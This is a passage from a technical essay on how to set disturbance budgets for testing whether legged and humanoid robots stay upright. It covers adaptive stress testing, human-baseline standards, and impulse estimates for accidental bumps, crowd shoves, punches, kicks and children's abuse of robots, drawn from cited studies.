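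Let x_t be the disturbance at step t, s_t the state of the simulation, and p(x | s) the probability density of disturbance x in state s. The search tries to

maximise p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(x_{T−1} | s_{T−1}), where s_T is a failure

An adversary trained by reinforcement learning can solve this with the following rewards:

| When | Reward |
|---|---|
| At each step before the end | log p(x \| s) |
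| At the end, if the system failed | a fixed bonus |
| At the end, if it did not | −d, where d measures how far it was from failing |

Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among the sequences that end in failure, the most likely one scores highest. The distance d makes a near miss score higher than an easy recovery. For a legged robot, d could be the gap between the capture point and the farthest spot the foot can reach. The bonus must be large enough that causing even an improbable fall scores higher than leaving the robot alone.

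This is a soft penalty, but each disturbance is penalized according to how improbable it is. The result depends heavily on the probability model. Suppose a robot falls after either one push of 20 N·s or two successive pushes of 12 N·s. If push sizes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 N·s, the penalty for a push of size x is x²/50. The single push has a penalty of 8 and the pair 5.8, so the pair is about nine times as likely. If the probability instead falls off exponentially, with a mean of 5 N·s, the penalty is x/5. The single push now has a penalty of 4 and the pair 4.8, so the single push is about twice as likely. A record with few large pushes might not be enough to tell which curve is right.

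In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020), the simulator returns the likelihood of the disturbance at every step, so the tester needs a complete probability model of disturbances. For a legged robot, the model would have to cover the size, direction and location of each push, as well as the chance of no push at all. Exceedance rates, which measure how often pushes exceed a given size, would be a starting point. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues allow the model to come from data or expert knowledge, and they assume that disturbances at different times are independent. That assumption may be reasonable for bumps in a corridor, but not for a teenager who kicks the robot, sees it stagger and kicks it again. If the tester makes every push up to some cap equally likely, all pushes are penalized equally and the method becomes an ordinary search under a hard limit.

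Adaptive stress testing also doesn't define a pass mark, and the probability of the most likely fall can be a poor measure of how often a robot falls. Suppose one controller can fall in only one way, with a probability of one in a million, and another can fall in a thousand ways, each with a probability of one in ten million. The first controller's most likely fall is ten times as probable, but the second controller falls a hundred times as often. The method is best for finding falls worth fixing, and the fall rate has to be calculated separately.

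A variant of the method runs two simulations in parallel and looks for the most likely failure that occurs in the new system but not in a baseline. The same team used it to compare a prototype collision-avoidance system, ACAS X, with its predecessor, TCAS. The search excludes hazards that defeat both systems, so its results depend heavily on the choice of baseline, which for a humanoid could be a person.

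### A competent person as the baseline

Car regulation already uses a human baseline. Where no more specific rule applies, the 2021 text of UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, sets the required performance at what "a competent and careful human driver" could achieve (text reproduced by the legal database Lexploria).

The regulation defines this with two computer models of a driver. They cover three motorway events: another car cuts in, the car ahead changes lane and reveals a slower one, or the car ahead brakes. A crash that the model driver avoids counts as preventable, and the automated car has to avoid it too. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, from the European Commission's research centre, explains that if a crash is unpreventable, the automated car can only make it less severe.

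In a simplified model, a car cuts in at a steady speed 10 m/s slower than the car behind it. If that car's driver reacts after one second and then brakes at 7 m/s², the gap shrinks by 10 m before braking and by another 10²/(2 × 7), or about 7 m, during braking. The driver therefore needs a gap of about 17 m, so a collision is preventable if the car cuts in 25 m ahead but not if it cuts in 15 m ahead.

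The weak point is that a model may not drive like a competent person. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* ran both models through 38 real near-crashes in which another car had cut in. One generally braked later than the human drivers had and crashed in three of the cases. The comparison is a little unfair to the model, because near-crashes exclude every case in which the human driver crashed. Late braking is still a problem, though, because a reference model that reacts slowly makes avoidable crashes look unavoidable and lets a slow machine pass.

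A balance standard could work in the same way. Take a person with a centre of mass 0.9 m up, for whom ω is 3.3 per second, who recovers from a push with a single step. The push puts the capture point Δv/ω ahead of the standing foot. By the time the other foot lands, t seconds later, this distance has grown by a factor of e^(ωt). If L is the farthest the foot can reach, the person stays up when

(Δv / ω) × e^(ωt) ≤ L

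With a reach of 0.8 m and a step that lands after 0.4 s, the limit is 0.71 m/s, or 47 N·s for someone who weighs 66 kg. If the step takes 0.5 s, the limit falls to 0.51 m/s, or 33 N·s. These inputs are guesses, and the model ignores the ankles and any further steps, which would both help the person recover. Even so, adding a tenth of a second to the assumed reaction lowers the pass level by more than a quarter. A balance model would need at least as much checking against real people as the driver models did.

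There are other difficulties:

- It isn't obvious which person to use. Drivers have to pass a test, which gives "competent" some meaning, but nobody needs a licence to stand up, and a 25-year-old and an 85-year-old would give very different limits.
- Many robots have no human counterpart. The G1 is about as tall as an eight-year-old, and a quadruped resembles no person at all.
- People often see a shove coming and brace for it. A tester would have to decide whether the reference person is looking.
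- A robot's fall may do more harm than a person's. Prather and Keller warn that a machine of over 60 kg could trap a toddler, a pet or an elderly person beneath it.

The last point seems the most serious. A human standard may be a reasonable minimum for adult-sized humanoids, but it can't set the whole budget, because pushes that would knock a person down still happen, and someone may be standing next to the robot when they do. The rule for unpreventable crashes is worth copying. A test can include a hit from a forklift, without expecting the humanoid to stay upright, and measure how the robot falls and what it lands on.

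### Attackers have no stable frequency

Deliberate attacks cause trouble for any budget based on likelihood. The objection runs as follows:

1. Such a budget needs to know how often each disturbance occurs.
2. Past frequencies predict future ones only while the causes stay the same.
3. Attackers adapt to what works. If a video shows a robot toppling when someone pulls its left arm, more people will pull left arms.
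4. Past counts therefore can't predict attacks, and a plausible budget can't include them.

The first two premises look sound. The third fits people who set out to topple a robot but is less convincing for the drunk or the child, who haven't studied its weak points. Insurers price vandalism from past claims, so its frequency can't be completely erratic. The conclusion also goes too far, because the premises rule out only budgets that rely on likelihood. The Machinery Regulation, for example, requires malicious attempts to be foreseeable but does not require an estimate of how often they occur.

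The usual reply is that an attacker's strength has a limit even if the number of attacks doesn't:

1. An unarmed person can disturb a robot only with their body.
2. The mass, speed and strength of a human body have limits that don't depend on motive.
3. Every shove or kick therefore has a maximum impulse, however often attacks occur.
4. A tester can set the cap at that maximum and assume that an attack will happen.

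The first premise leaves out bats, ropes, trolleys and hackers, and a group can push harder than one person. A budget based on this premise therefore has to specify the kind of attacker it covers. The second premise is sound, and measurements of human strength can supply the numbers.

The fourth step is the weak one, because the maximum may be too strong to be useful. If an 80 kg person runs into a 66 kg robot at 5 m/s and the two move on together, the robot receives an impulse of 181 N·s and its Δv is 2.7 m/s, nearly four times the limit for the faster of the two model people above. The robot would probably fall with every current controller, so the test couldn't rank them.

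It helps to separate how often attacks happen from what they do:

falls per year from attacks = attacks per year × share of attacks that cause a fall

The share of attacks that make a robot fall is much more stable than the number of attacks, because a popular video can change the number overnight but doesn't make people stronger. If a robot falls in 10% of attacks, one attack a month means about one fall a year, and one a day means 36 or 37. The tester can report the 10%, and the site's operator can estimate the number of attacks. The adversary can still choose the place and moment of each push, but the tester should draw the push's strength from measurements of people.

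## Accidental bumps

An accidental bump is a contact not intended to move the robot. For example, a visitor looking at a phone might walk into the robot, a worker might back a trolley into its legs, a door might open into it, or a crane load might swing into its shoulder. Hardly anyone measures such contacts, but the striker's mass and speed are enough for a rough estimate.

### A person walks into a robot

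Suppose an 80 kg person walks at 1.4 m/s, a normal pace, into a 35 kg humanoid that is standing still. If the two move together after the collision, they share the person's momentum of 112 kg·m/s, so the robot's Δv is 112 / (80 + 35) = 0.97 m/s and the impulse is 34 N·s. For a 15 kg quadruped, the same calculation gives 1.18 m/s and 18 N·s.

These are large disturbances. Liu's hardest test push on the G1 delivered 30 N·s, and the robot recovered from it only 68% of the time. If the humanoid is also walking towards the person at 0.5 m/s, the closing speed is 1.9 m/s and the impulse rises to 46 N·s.

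The same calculation works for objects. The masses and speeds below are assumptions.

| Striker | Mass | Speed | Impulse on humanoid | Humanoid's Δv | Quadruped's Δv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking person | 80 kg | 1.4 m/s | 34 N·s | 0.97 m/s | 1.18 m/s |
| Loaded trolley | 150 kg | 1.0 m/s | 28 N·s | 0.81 m/s | 0.91 m/s |
| Hanging load | 200 kg | 0.5 m/s | 15 N·s | 0.43 m/s | 0.47 m/s |
| Edge of a 40 kg door | 13 kg | 1.0 m/s | 10 N·s | 0.28 m/s | 0.47 m/s |

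The door counts as only 13 kg because it turns on its hinges, and a uniform door struck at its edge behaves like a free mass one third as heavy as the door. The trolley is probably worse than its Δv indicates because it hits the shins and can sweep the feet from under the body.

### What makes the bump harder or softer

The 34 N·s estimate assumes a square hit, no rebound and a person who neither brakes nor keeps pushing. Changing one assumption at a time gives a wide range:

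| Change | Impulse | Humanoid's Δv |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 N·s | 0.97 m/s |
| Strong rebound (e = 0.8) | 61 N·s | 1.75 m/s |
| Person keeps walking at 1.4 m/s | 49 N·s | 1.40 m/s |
| Only half of the person's mass takes part | 26 N·s | 0.75 m/s |
| Person slows to 0.7 m/s before contact | 17 N·s | 0.49 m/s |
| Glancing hit at 60° | 17 N·s | 0.49 m/s |

The rebound value comes from a crowd simulation. *Modelling physical contacts to evaluate the individual risk in a dense crowd* (Wang, Shen and Weng, 2023) assumes e = 0.8 for two upright people. A ball with that value would bounce back to 64 cm when dropped from 1 m, which seems far too springy for a human body. The simulated impulses did come close to those in an experiment in which someone moved into a line of standing people at 0.35 m/s. But people in a line can push off with their muscles, and the formula would count this as rebound.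 A value near zero seems more realistic for someone who walks into a robot without noticing it.

In a glancing hit between smooth surfaces, only the velocity component pointing from one body into the other contributes to the impulse. This component is v × cos θ, where θ is the angle between the walking direction and the line of contact, so a 60° hit delivers half the impulse of a head-on hit at the same speed. A bag strap that catches on the robot's arm would add a sideways pull.

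A person who sees the robot late can still slow down considerably before impact. Braking at 3 m/s² for the last quarter of a second reduces their speed by 0.75 m/s, slightly more than half of the walking speed.

Soft tissue mainly changes the force and the duration. If the contact acts like a spring of stiffness k, the peak force is

F = v × √(μk), where μ = m₁m₂ / (m₁ + m₂)

Values for k exist because makers of collaborative robots, arms that share a workspace with people, have to limit how hard the robots hit someone. According to the online guide *Cobot Safety*, the technical specification ISO/TS 15066 lists a stiffness of 25 N/mm for the chest and 35 N/mm for the back and shoulders. It also lists an effective mass of 40 kg for the trunk, which is less than the mass of a whole person because the limbs and head are only loosely coupled to the trunk.

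Using 40 kg instead of 80 kg for the person's colliding mass gives an impulse of 26 N·s on the humanoid. The force peaks at about 960 N after 0.04 s for a chest hit, and at 1,130 N slightly sooner for a shoulder hit with the same impulse. The rest of the person's body follows a moment later and can add to the impulse, so the total is probably between 26 and 34 N·s.

The specification is meant to prevent injury, so it is an imperfect source for balance tests. Fraunhofer IFF (2021), a German research institute, applied impacts and pinching loads to more than 100 volunteers and calculated force and pressure limits for all 29 body parts in the specification. These limits describe what people can tolerate, but someone who isn't looking can walk into a robot harder than that. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, re-examine the assumptions behind the specification's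 limits and calculate how much performance robots lose through common approximations.

IFA, the research institute of Germany's accident insurers, warns that the spring in a measuring device may be stiffer or softer than the body part it represents, so testers have to convert the force they read.

### Crash tests with a robot

Records of collisions between mobile robots and pedestrians that include a speed or a force are hard to find. The best substitute is a set of crash tests by Paez-Granados and Billard (2022), reported in *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*. They drove a wheeled robot into dummies at 1.0, 1.5 and 3.1 m/s. The top speed represents a head-on collision between a pedestrian and a robot, each moving at about 1.5 m/s.

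At 3.1 m/s, the peak force on the chest of a 15 kg child dummy was 1,260 N when the robot weighed 60 kg and 1,270 N when it weighed 133 kg. The spring formula, with the adult chest stiffness, gives 1,700 N and 1,800 N, which is 35 to 42% too high, but the stiffness of a child dummy's chest may differ from an adult's. The formula still explains why more than doubling the robot's mass made so little difference, since the reduced mass μ depends mostly on the lighter body.

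If the dummy and the 60 kg robot moved together after the collision, the robot received about 37 N·s, which would change its speed by 0.62 m/s. Even a small child can therefore disturb a robot considerably when both are moving fast. Paez-Granados and Billard published their force recordings, so anyone could calculate the true impulse.

The tests leave out collisions between an adult's trunk and the robot's trunk, the case that matters most for humanoids. They hit the adult dummy only on the lower legs, where a low robot would strike. Dummies also can't brake, put out their hands or take a step.

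### Forces between people

*A literature review of contacting force measurement methods for pedestrian crowds* (Zhao, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) collects measurements of contact forces in crowds. In one study, an experimenter wearing pressure sensors on the back and arms rode Beijing's underground at rush hour and recorded a peak force of about 90 N. In an experiment at a bottleneck, researchers measured 90.7 N for a tenth of a second. In a third study, the force rose from 78 to 506 N as people filled more of the available space.

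A force of 90.7 N for 0.1 s is an impulse of 9 N·s, about a quarter of the collision estimate. This doesn't refute the estimate, because people in a packed carriage barely move relative to one another. The sensors may also have missed part of the force. The bottleneck experiment used six sensors, each a 4.4 cm square, to cover the back. The review itself may contain a mix-up, since it lists a peak of about 90 N for three separate studies.

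The 506 N figure measures the force squeezing the body, which Wang and colleagues distinguish from the net force on a person. A robot with 500 N on its front and 500 N on its back may be damaged, but it has no net push to resist. Applying 506 N as a one-sided push would therefore be a far harsher load than the crowd produced.

People also brace themselves with their hands when they bump into someone. Zhao and colleagues report lower peak forces when people were able to do this, in an experiment with six young men standing up to 30 cm apart. Bracing reduces the impulse on the other person only if the arms give the striker time to brake with the feet, so peak force alone would overstate the benefit.

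Wang and colleagues note that the impulse of a push may grow or shrink as it passes from one person to the next in a queue, because people change posture as they lose balance. One likely reason for growth is that gravity adds momentum to someone who is toppling. A robot in a queue could therefore receive a larger impulse than the original bump.

Better data on accidental bumps may already exist. *Exploring Dense Crowd Dynamics* (2025) describes a large set of experiments on balance recovery in dense groups, with full-body motion recordings. It also covers an experiment that links the impulse a person passes on to an obstacle with the recovery step they take. A robot test needs data on both together, but according to the review, such experiments are very difficult on a larger scale.

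### How hard researchers push volunteers

In balance studies, researchers deliberately push people, who wear a harness, with a known force. Many of the numbers in the results are only the levels the researchers chose, which limits their use as a disturbance budget for robots.

*Pelvis perturbations in various directions while standing in staggered stance* (van Mierlo, Ormiston and colleagues, 2023) reports pushing ten young adults who stood with one foot in front of the other. The pushes lasted 150 ms and reached 12% of body weight, which gives a Δv of 0.18 m/s. In two of the eight directions, people had to step in more than 60% of the strongest pushes. Those pushes were therefore near a stepping limit, but the study was about balancing with the feet in place and didn't measure how strong a push causes a fall.

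In *Influence of Treadmill Speed and Perturbation Intensity on Selection of Balancing Strategies*, Matjačić, Zadravec and Olenšek (2019) pushed ten men sideways as they walked slowly. They liken a push at the waist to bumping into someone in a crowd. Their strongest push had a Δv of 0.22 m/s. By the collision estimate, an 80 kg person who walks into one of these men at 1.4 m/s would cause a Δv of about 0.7 m/s, so the pushes represent gentle bumps.

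Two studies did measure how much force makes people step. In *Predicting reactive stepping in response to perturbations by using a classification approach*, Emmens, van Asseldonk and colleagues (2020) pushed ten young adults for 0.2 s while the participants counted backwards in thirteens. On average, the strongest push they withstood without stepping was 11% of body weight forwards and 7.4% backwards. In *Force-Controlled Balance Perturbations Associated with Falls in Older People*, Sturnieks, Menant and colleagues (2013) pulled at the waists of 242 people with an average age of 80. The participants stepped at 50 N forwards, 46 N backwards and 70 N sideways.

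The pull in the second study grew for 0.3 s, held for 0.2 s and faded over 0.1 s. Its impulse is 0.4 s times the peak force, so the forward pull delivered 20 N·s.

| Study | Push or pull | Δv | What the number marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Mierlo and colleagues | 0.15 s, standing | 0.04–0.18 m/s | test levels, the highest partly a stepping limit |
| Matjačić and colleagues | 0.15 s, slow walking | 0.07–0.22 m/s | test levels |
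| Emmens and colleagues | 0.2 s, standing | 0.22 m/s forwards, 0.15 m/s backwards | stepping limit, young adults |
| Sturnieks and colleagues | 0.6 s, standing | 0.28 m/s forwards, 0.26 m/s backwards, 0.39 m/s sideways | stepping limit, older adults |

The table's results for 80-year-olds and students aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that the older group has better balance. The older group was pulled slowly and could push back with their feet during the pull. They were also told to step only if they had to, while the young adults could respond naturally. As a share of body weight, the older group's forward limit was 7%, compared with 11% for the young adults.

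People may also step before they have to. *Study of Human Push Recovery* (2018) found a blurred boundary between keeping the feet in place and stepping, at v = −3p + 0.3, where p is the position of the centre of mass and v is its speed. This rearranges to p + v/3 = 0.1, which has the form of the capture-point formula with ω = 3 per second. With p in metres, people switch to stepping when the capture point is about 10 cm out.

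A step is a normal way to recover, so none of these limits is a good cap for a robot test. A cap of 0.2 m/s would leave out most of the bumps in the first table.

### Tests that reached the limit of recovery

Moglo and Smeesters, in *The Threshold of Balance Recovery*, increased the load on six young adults until they could no longer recover with a single step. The limit for a forward pull was 466 N on average when they walked at about 1.8 m/s, and 368 N at 2.1 m/s. These limits can't be converted to impulses without the duration of the pull. A 466 N pull would change a 67 kg person's speed by 0.7 m/s if it lasted 0.1 s, and by 2.1 m/s if it lasted 0.3 s.

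In their other test, which is more useful here, they held people in a forward lean and let go. The greatest lean from which people could recover with one step averaged 27°. At that angle, a centre of mass 0.9 m from the ankle is 0.41 m ahead of it. In the pendulum model, an upright person would need a Δv of about 1.4 m/s to put the capture point that far forward.

This also provides a check on the one-step formula for a competent person, (Δv / ω) × e^(ωt) ≤ L. The participants' steps landed about 0.43 s after release and were 0.98 m long, which gives a limit of 0.79 m/s, less than the participants withstood. Pressing on the toes, perhaps 18 cm ahead of the ankle, while the other leg swings forward would account for most of the difference. The capture point is then 1.14 m out when the foot lands, within reach of the front of that foot. A standard based on the formula without the ankles would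 therefore be too lenient on robots.

The 1.4 m/s figure is probably too high for a surprise bump, since people in a lean know they are about to fall. But a healthy young adult should usually stay upright after a walking collision of about 0.7 m/s. This estimate doesn't extend to older people. Batcir, Shani and colleagues (2022), in *Characteristics of step responses following varying magnitudes of unexpected lateral perturbations*, shifted the floor sideways under 84 people with an average age of 79, at 13 increasing magnitudes. In 17 trials, participants fell into the harness or had to grab something or someone. A moving floor drags the feet away instead of pushing the trunk, so these results are better evidence about slips than about bumps.

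### How often it happens

*Physics-based modeling and data representation of pedestrian pairwise interactions* (Corbetta, Meeusen and colleagues, 2018) comes closest to a count of bumps between people. For six months, overhead sensors tracked pedestrians in a walkway at Eindhoven station and recorded about five million paths. From these, the researchers picked out 9,089 encounters in which two people walked towards each other with nobody else close by. They counted about 40 of these as collisions because the two people came within 0.5 m of each other, roughly the diameter of a body.

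That is one encounter in 227, or 0.44%. With only 40 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 0.6%. At the same rate, a robot that met 30 people an hour in a corridor would have a bump about once every eight hours.

Most of these bumps would probably be mild. The sensors measured the distance between two people, not contact or force, and some pairs passed within about 0.3 m, presumably by turning their shoulders. Two people who brush past each other move almost parallel to the surfaces that touch, so little of their speed is directed into the contact. They had often slowed down beforehand, and only 0.2% were running.

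A robot may be bumped more or less often than a person. When two people in the station headed straight for each other, they passed about 0.75 m apart on average, and either could step aside. If a robot holds its course, only the person can avoid the collision. People may also keep their distance from an unfamiliar machine, or come closer to look at it. The count leaves out crowds, blind corners, trolleys and people who step backwards, which could easily produce more hard bumps than head-on encounters.

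Accident records don't fill this gap. Paez-Granados and Billard cite 14,651 reported e-scooter accidents in the United States in 2018, but such reports miss most harmless contacts, and the total doesn't come with hours of use. They also note that data on the risk to bystanders are limited or missing. Nobody seems to have published a count of accidental bumps into legged robots, with or without their force, so we don't know how often such bumps exceed 34 N·s.

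## Deliberate shoves, kicks and punches

A deliberate shove can deliver more impulse than the 34 N·s estimated for a walking collision, because someone who shoves a robot on purpose keeps pushing as it gives way, while someone who bumps into it by accident usually tries to stop. It is hard to say how much more, because according to *Exploring Dense Crowd Dynamics*, researchers have mostly studied how people react to pushes, and basic information about the pushes is missing.

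### Pushes in a queue

The most useful measurements come from *Forward propagation of a push through a row of people* (Feldmann and Adrian, 2023), a study at the German research centre in Jülich of how far a push travels through a queue. Five people lined up facing away from a punching bag that hung horizontally from the ceiling. An experimenter pushed the bag by hand into the last person's back at shoulder height. A pressure pad on the bag, about 25 cm square, recorded the force, and the researchers used this to calculate the impulse.

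They recruited 14 volunteers aged 19 to 55 and analysed 97 pushes, which by their own account involved eight different people. The experimenter aimed for weak, medium and strong pushes, and the volunteers stood at three different distances from each other:

- When they stood as close together as possible, all five moved forward however weak the push was.
- At elbow distance, all five moved once the impulse exceeded 75 N·s.
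- At arm's length, it took about 90 N·s.

When there was no wall in front of the queue, stronger pushes travelled further, up to about 110 N·s. Some pushes were stronger than that, but the distance levelled off at about 3 m, probably because the push had already passed through the whole queue.

*Propagation of controlled frontward impulses through standing crowds* (Feldmann, Adrian and Boltes, 2024) extended the experiment to rows of 20 and groups of up to 36. The same experimenter again aimed for weak, medium and strong pushes, but the impulses were larger than in the rows of five. On average, the push weakened along the row. When people stood staggered instead of in straight rows, it spread sideways and moved more people by smaller distances.

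In some trials the experimenter announced the push, and in others it came after a random wait during which the volunteers recited the alphabet backwards. The warning made no significant difference to how far or how fast the push travelled. Bracing may therefore help less than expected, but the evidence is weak because even the distracted volunteers knew a push was coming, and the study measured the spread of movement rather than falls.

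### What 90 N·s would do to a robot

Dividing 90 N·s by mass gives a Δv of 1.3 m/s for a 70 kg person and 2.6 m/s for a 35 kg humanoid. The second figure is close to the 3.0 m/s that Lee and colleagues used as their main test on the G1, a push that looked extreme compared with a boxer's punch. But this conversion has two problems.

First, these pushes are slow. Feldmann, Chatagnon and colleagues (2024) report an average duration of 0.69 s in a second analysis of the same 97 trials, *Temporal segmentation of motion propagation in response to an external impulse*. In that time people push back with their feet, take a step or lean on the person in front, so the real change of speed is lower than 1.3 m/s.

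A robot also has time to respond during the shove, since 0.69 s is about 35 controller updates. A 90 N·s push of that length has an average force of 130 N. To hold the capture point still against that force without stepping, the 35 kg robot would have to move its pivot 27 cm ahead, well beyond its toes, so it has to step before the push ends. The 3.0 m/s test is much harsher than the Jülich shove because it changes the robot's speed instantly, leaving no time to step during the push.

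The second problem is that a light robot gives way when pushed. In the trials without a wall, the measured impulse was often larger when the volunteers stood close together. Feldmann and Adrian suggest that the first person soon pressed against the second, so the bag met more resistance. With a wall in front, the pattern reversed. They think the experimenter may have pushed more gently near the wall to avoid injuries, so the trials don't isolate the effect of resistance.

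A simple calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a push gives 90 N·s to a 70 kg body that is free to move, and the same person then shoves a 35 kg robot. The result depends on what the pusher keeps constant:

| Pusher keeps constant | Impulse on the robot | Robot's Δv |
|---|---|---|
| Force and duration | 90 N·s | 2.6 m/s |
| Force and distance | 64 N·s | 1.8 m/s |
| Final speed of the hands | 45 N·s | 1.3 m/s |

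The middle row follows from equating work and kinetic energy. A force F over a distance d does work F × d, which becomes the kinetic energy ½mv². The impulse mv is then √(2mFd), so halving the mass reduces the impulse by a factor of √2.

The middle row seems the most realistic for a shove with the arms, because their reach is limited. A steady 130 N for 0.69 s would move a free 70 kg body by 44 cm, which is a plausible arm stroke. A pusher who steps forward can keep contact for longer, which raises the impulse, but muscles produce less force when they shorten quickly, which lowers it. I can only guess at the size of these effects, so testers should measure them, for example by having people shove a wheeled dummy loaded first to 35 kg and then to 70 kg.

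The data have other limits. One person did all the pushing, so the results don't show how much people differ in strength. That person was also trying not to hurt anyone, which may not be true of an angry stranger. The pad measured only the force at right angles to its surface. It took 34 readings a second, or about 23 during an average push, which is enough to measure the impulse, but it could miss a brief peak in force.

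Measured impulses varied about as much among pushes that people judged equally strong as they did between the weak, medium and strong categories, so people's impressions can't replace sensor measurements.

### Punches, and why peak force misleads

In *Biomechanical assessment of various punching techniques*, Adamec, Hofer and colleagues (2020) had 50 people without regular fight training hit a padded force plate on a wall. Each person made three attempts with each technique and each hand, and the analysis used the attempt with the highest impulse. With the dominant fist, the impulse averaged 19.6 N·s and ranged from 9.0 to 37.8 N·s. Contact lasted 26 ms on average, so a controller that runs 50 times a second updates only once or twice during the punch.

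Open-palm slaps had a higher peak force than punches (2,215 N compared with 1,523 N) but a lower impulse (15.0 N·s compared with 19.6 N·s), so a punch does more to unbalance a robot. A 90 N·s shove of average duration has about a twelfth of the punch's peak force but 4.6 times its impulse.

*Associations between Body Segment Mass and Punch, Front Kick, or Countermovement Jump* found that, in military cadets, body mass and limb mass were more closely related to the impulse of punches and front kicks than to their peak force. Impulse is therefore easier to predict than peak force for a heavier or lighter attacker.

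The Digit impact study compared its hardest hits with an Olympic boxer's punch of 26.5 kg·m/s. That number matches the product of the average fist speed (9.14 m/s) and average effective punch mass (2.9 kg) in *Biomechanics of the head for Olympic boxer punches to the face* (Walilko, Viano and Bir, 2005), in which seven boxers punched a crash-test dummy in the face.

The effective mass is this low because the arm is only loosely coupled to the trunk. It averaged 2.6 kg for the untrained volunteers, so the Olympic boxers' advantage came mostly from speed. The boxers' average peak force was 3,427 N, more than twice that of the untrained punchers, but their momentum was only about a third higher. The two groups hit different targets, so this comparison is rough.

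Other boxers come out in the same range. In *Biomechanics of the lead straight punch of different level boxers*, elite boxers delivered 24.7 N·s and juniors 16.8 N·s. (The paper prints the unit as N·ms, which would make an elite punch weaker than a tap with a finger, so this is presumably a misprint.)

### Kicks

Trained kickers deliver more impulse than boxers. *A biomechanical analysis of the roundhouse kicking technique of expert practitioners* compares three martial arts, and the table lists the paper's averages alongside the values for other blows. The last column gives each impulse divided by 35 kg.

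| Blow | Impulse | Δv of a 35 kg robot |
|---|---|---|
| Slap, untrained | 15.0 N·s | 0.43 m/s |
| Punch, untrained | 19.6 N·s | 0.56 m/s |
| Punch, Olympic boxers | 26.5 N·s | 0.76 m/s |
| Roundhouse kick, karate experts | 30.9 N·s | 0.88 m/s |
| Roundhouse kick, Muay Thai experts | 38.1 N·s | 1.09 m/s |
| Roundhouse kick, taekwondo experts | 38.8 N·s | 1.11 m/s |
| Jülich shove, reduced for a light robot | 64 N·s | 1.8 m/s |

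The impact forces of these kicks averaged 1,211 to 1,547 N. Contact lasted roughly 25 to 40 ms, depending on whether those are mean or peak forces within each kick.

An ordinary shove therefore seems to threaten balance more than an expert's roundhouse kick, but the kick is more likely to break something because it concentrates its force in a small area and a short time.

Passers-by probably kick less hard than these experts, since *A Systematic Review of Dynamic Forces and Kinematic Indicators* found that elite fighters kicked with more force than novices. But it also found that front kicks had more force than roundhouse kicks at every level of experience. A front kick in which someone plants a foot on the robot's chest and straightens the leg is close to a shove, so it could exceed 39 N·s.

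The highest force in *Impact Force and Velocities for Kicking Strikes in Combat Sports*, a review of kicking studies, is 9,015 N for a side kick. This force can't be converted to an impulse without a contact time. If it followed half a sine wave, the kick would deliver 57 N·s in 10 ms or 115 N·s in 20 ms.

How much a robot gives way matters less for a punch than for a shove. A fist with an effective mass of 2.6 kg delivers about 7% less impulse to a free 35 kg robot than to a wall. A leg has more mass, so the reduction is larger. Adamec and colleagues cite a study of stamping that assumed 15 kg for the foot and leg, which would make the reduction 30%.

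*The Advantage of Standing Up to Fight* describes people hitting a target that gives way, a 45 kg punching bag hung on two-metre chains. An accelerometer on the bag gave the force as mass times acceleration. Such a bag would suit measurements of kicks and punches for robot tests but not shoves, because a pendulum of that length takes only about 0.7 s to swing from its lowest point to its highest. Gravity would be pulling the bag back for much of a 0.69 s shove.

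### Where the blow lands

Many kicks land low and rotate the robot as well as push it, so Δv describes only part of their effect. Suppose a 35 N·s kick hits a 1.27 m robot 0.3 m above the floor, which is 0.4 m below its centre of mass. If the robot were a free uniform rod, its centre of mass would move at 1.0 m/s and its body would rotate at about 170° per second, with the feet swinging away from the kicker and the head tipping towards them.

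A real robot has jointed legs, so the effect of a kick depends on which leg it hits. A kick to the standing leg can knock away the robot's only support, and the robot can't use foot placement to recover until the other foot lands. A kick to the swinging leg passes less momentum to the body because the leg gives way. For example, if the struck part of the leg and the kicker's foot have the same effective mass, the leg receives half the impulse that a wall would. But the foot may then land in the wrong place, and the robot may fall even though the blow barely moved its trunk.

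A budget should therefore list kicks to the legs separately from blows to the trunk. A simulator that models disturbances by changing the trunk's speed can't reproduce kicks to the legs.

### People do attack robots

The best evidence comes from a shopping mall in Japan. In *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots*, Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues (2015) report that children repeatedly blocked a robot's way and some kicked or punched it. In a follow-up, *Why do children abuse robots?* (2016), Nomura, Kanda and colleagues let children interact freely with the robot. Over 13 hours of observation, they obtained 23 usable interviews with children aged five to nine who had seriously abused it. Most said they were curious about the robot's reaction or enjoyed the abuse, and about half believed the robot could perceive what they were doing.

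That is 1.8 children an hour, which is a very high rate for a robot that operates all day. The rate is based on the number of children rather than blows, and it can't be applied to other places because the mall was full of families and the robot was there to attract attention.

A small child's blow would probably disturb a robot only mildly. In the punching study, men delivered an impulse of 0.26 N·s per kilogram of body mass and women 0.25. At that ratio, a 25 kg child would deliver about 6 N·s, which changes the speed of a 35 kg robot by 0.18 m/s. Children punch with less skill than adults, so this may be an overestimate. A child hanging on the robot or running into it would disturb it more.

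Adults attack robots too. In 2017, police in Mountain View, California, arrested a man accused of drunkenly knocking over a security robot that weighed about 136 kg. A lawsuit filed in Texas in November 2025 alleges that a livestreamer punched a humanoid called Rizzbot, put it in a chokehold and threw it to the ground. These cases show that attacks happen, but estimating a rate would also require knowing how many hours the robots were in use.

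### One blow or many

The alleged attack on Rizzbot shows why a test should distinguish a single blow from sustained abuse. Once someone has lifted a robot off its feet, no balance controller can keep it upright. Blows that are harmless one at a time can also add up. Three 30 N·s kicks in the same direction within a second deliver as much impulse as the 90 N·s shove, though the robot may absorb part of that impulse by stepping between kicks.

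Children come in groups and copy each other, so repeated blows are much more common than they would be if attackers arrived independently. At the mall's rate of 1.8 attackers an hour, a second independent attacker would arrive within ten seconds of the first only about once in 200 times. A tester should therefore treat an attack by a group as one event with several blows.

Staying upright is also a poor goal during sustained abuse, since each recovery gives the attackers another chance. Moving away may work better. Brščić and colleagues built a statistical model of when abuse was likely and had the robot leave before it started, which reduced abuse in the mall. A legged robot that can't get away could lower itself to the floor, where it is harder to knock over.

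### Should a robot have to survive a kick?

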